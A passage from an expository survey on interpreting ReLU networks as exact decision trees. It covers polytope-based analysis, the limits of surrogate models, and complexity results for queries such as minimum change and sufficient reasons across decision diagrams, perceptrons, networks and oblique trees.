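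In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argue for interpreting networks through regions, or polytopes, rather than directions, which they say can't describe how a network uses its nonlinearities. In experiments on image classifiers and language models, they found that polytopes could identify parts of the activation space with a single meaning, which directions generally could not. Boundaries between polytopes were also denser where the meaning changed.

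These findings support using regions as a unit of analysis, but they concern activations inside a network. They don't show that a complete list of regions in the input space would help a reader. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) treats it as an open question whether directions are enough or whether the added complexity of polytopes makes networks easier to interpret.

### Faults that a simpler model can hide

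The exact form is most useful when the network is small and the details matter. For example, Aytekin's five-leaf tree shows that the parabola network produces negative outputs, which a fitted surrogate might smooth out.

A surrogate can even reproduce every class without showing how the score behaves. In the example network, the test x1 − x2 > 1 always gives the right class, but it could mislead a reader into thinking that the score depends only on x1 − x2. The network returns 2 at (3, 1) and 1 at (2, 0), although x1 − x2 is 2 at both points. This matters to a lender who uses the score to set an interest rate, though not to someone who needs only the class.

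*A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) studies this difference between classes and scores in networks with one hidden layer. Kumar uses the geometric simplicity of decision boundaries as a notion of interpretability and measures it with Radon total variation. For a function of one input that is flat at both ends, this is the total amount by which its slope changes. A ramp from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.1 has a value of 20, because its slope rises from 0 to 10 and falls back to 0. Over a width of 0.01 the value is 200, and for a sudden step it is infinite.

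An axis-aligned tree jumps between 0 and 1 at the edges of its boxes, so its value is infinite too. However, Kumar constructs a smooth score with a finite value that reaches a fixed threshold at every point inside a given box and nowhere else. The network and the tree agree on every class, although their scores differ. High classification accuracy therefore can't show whether a network's score follows the tree's splits. The experiments used synthetic rectangles and did not test whether people find geometrically simple boundaries easier to understand.

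### Questions that a computer can answer

A computer can search a tree that no person could read. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare types of model by how hard it is to answer questions about them. Their models take yes/no features and output one of two classes. They study three questions, which they call *queries*:

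- *Minimum change required:* Can changing at most k features of an input change its class?
- *Minimum sufficient reason:* Is there a set of at most k features whose values guarantee the input's class, whatever the other features are?
- *Count completions:* Given the values of only some features, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to the positive class?

An example tree first tests binary feature a. If a is 1, the class is positive when b is 1, and if a is 0, the class is positive when c is 1. For an input with all three features equal to 1, changing b alone changes the class. The values of a and b together are a sufficient reason for the positive class. So are the values of b and c, even though the input's path never tests c. No single feature is enough. For example, only two of the four inputs with a equal to 1 are positive.

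Barceló and colleagues call one type of model strictly more interpretable than another for a query if answering that query for the first type belongs to a lower complexity class. They compare ReLU networks with perceptrons, which consist of a single oblique test, and with *free binary decision diagrams*, which test one feature per node and never repeat a feature on a path. Ordinary decision trees over yes/no features are a special case of these diagrams.

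| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Polynomial-time problems have efficient algorithms. NP-complete problems are as hard as Boolean satisfiability, and #P-complete problems are as hard as counting the solutions to a satisfiability problem. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are widely believed to remain hard even with a fast solver for NP problems.

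Two of the queries are easy for diagrams because a computer can work from the leaves upwards. To count completions, it finds the share of positive completions below each node. If the node's feature is unknown, this is the average of the shares on its two branches. To find the minimum change, it counts the changes needed on each branch, adds 1 for the branch that the input doesn't take, and keeps the smaller number. For a perceptron, it can find the minimum change by ranking the features by weight and first changing those that move the score furthest towards the other class.

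#### Sufficient reasons are harder

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, but finding one that contains no unnecessary features is easy. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) tests whether a set of features is sufficient by fixing their values, removing the branches those values rule out, and checking that all remaining leaves have the same class. Starting with a sufficient set, one can then try removing each feature in turn, putting it back if the set is no longer sufficient without it.

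A tree's classification of an input may have many sufficient reasons. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) reports that one image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons under one tree, some very different from each other. Showing a reader just one could give a misleading idea of which pixels matter.

Finding a sufficient reason is no easier when its features need only make the same class highly probable, rather than guarantee it. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that finding such a probabilistic reason with no unnecessary features is NP-hard even for decision trees. For ReLU networks, *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) extends the hardness results to continuous inputs and proves that even approximating the size of the smallest sufficient reason is hard.

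Stating the question formally can also be difficult. *ExplAIner* (2026), which presents a language for such queries, proves that an earlier logic called FOIL has no formula for the smallest sufficient reason, even for trees. The proof uses trees in which an input has exactly two reasons, one with n features and the other with p. Choosing the smaller requires comparing n and p, which no single FOIL formula can do for all sizes.

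### Do the results apply to oblique trees?

The results for decision diagrams do not apply directly to exact trees, because exact trees use oblique tests, which compare a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold. With yes/no inputs, these trees lose most of the advantage that decision diagrams have. A single oblique test is a perceptron, so counting the ways to complete a partial input that produce a given output is #P-complete even for a tree with two leaves.

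Finding the minimum change becomes hard with just two tests. Suppose the first checks whether a weighted sum of the features is at least 1,000, the second checks whether it is at most 1,000, and the class is positive only if both hold. A positive input then exists only if some of the weights add up to exactly 1,000. Deciding whether such weights exist, for arbitrary weights and totals, is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. A tree with three leaves can therefore be as hard to query as a network, although in this construction the problem is hard only when the weights are very large.

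Exact trees are easier to analyse when the inputs are numerical. A computer can check whether the values of some features are sufficient to determine the class by fixing those values and using a linear program for each leaf to look for an input with another class. Linear programs can also find the smallest change to an input that changes its class, if the size of a change is the sum of the amounts by which the features move. Both tasks take polynomial time in the size of the tree. Minimising the number of changed features is still NP-hard. Calculating the exact volume of the positive inputs, the counterpart of counting them, is #P-hard even for one oblique test on a cube.

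The example network's local affine map doesn't explain the negative class at (0, 1), but a sufficient reason can. Suppose both features range from 0 to 3. If x1 stays at 0, no value of x2 leads to a positive leaf, so x1 = 0 is a sufficient reason. The value x2 = 1 is not a sufficient reason, because the class is positive at (3, 1). The explanation x1 = 0 is exact and short, and it covers more than one activation region.

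### The cost of building the tree first

An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the tree can take time exponential in the size of the network. Suppose a query takes one microsecond per leaf. A full tree for 50 hidden units has 2^50 leaves, so the query would take about 36 years. If the 50 units form one layer with two inputs, the tree has at most 1,276 feasible leaves, and the query takes about a millisecond.

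Unless P = NP, no method can convert every network in polynomial time into a model that answers the minimum-change query in polynomial time, because the two steps together would solve an NP-complete problem efficiently. The conversion is worthwhile mainly when a network has few regions and someone wants to ask many questions about it. For a single question, a method such as branch and bound may find the answer without building the whole tree.

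Under a further assumption from complexity theory, Barceló and colleagues also prove that the minimum-change query is harder to answer for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, provided the weights have few digits. Like their other results, this describes the worst case, so a particular deep network may still be easy to query.

Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definition is the right one, because most definitions of interpretability refer to people. They acknowledge that the ranking depends on the query, because perceptrons are easier than diagrams for sufficient reasons but harder for counting. A computer can also quickly find an answer that is unreadable, such as a sufficient reason with 300 pixels. Monke and colleagues suggest using local linear models for "what-if" questions, but leave this to future work. They also call for a user study to test whether exact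 explanations help people in practice.
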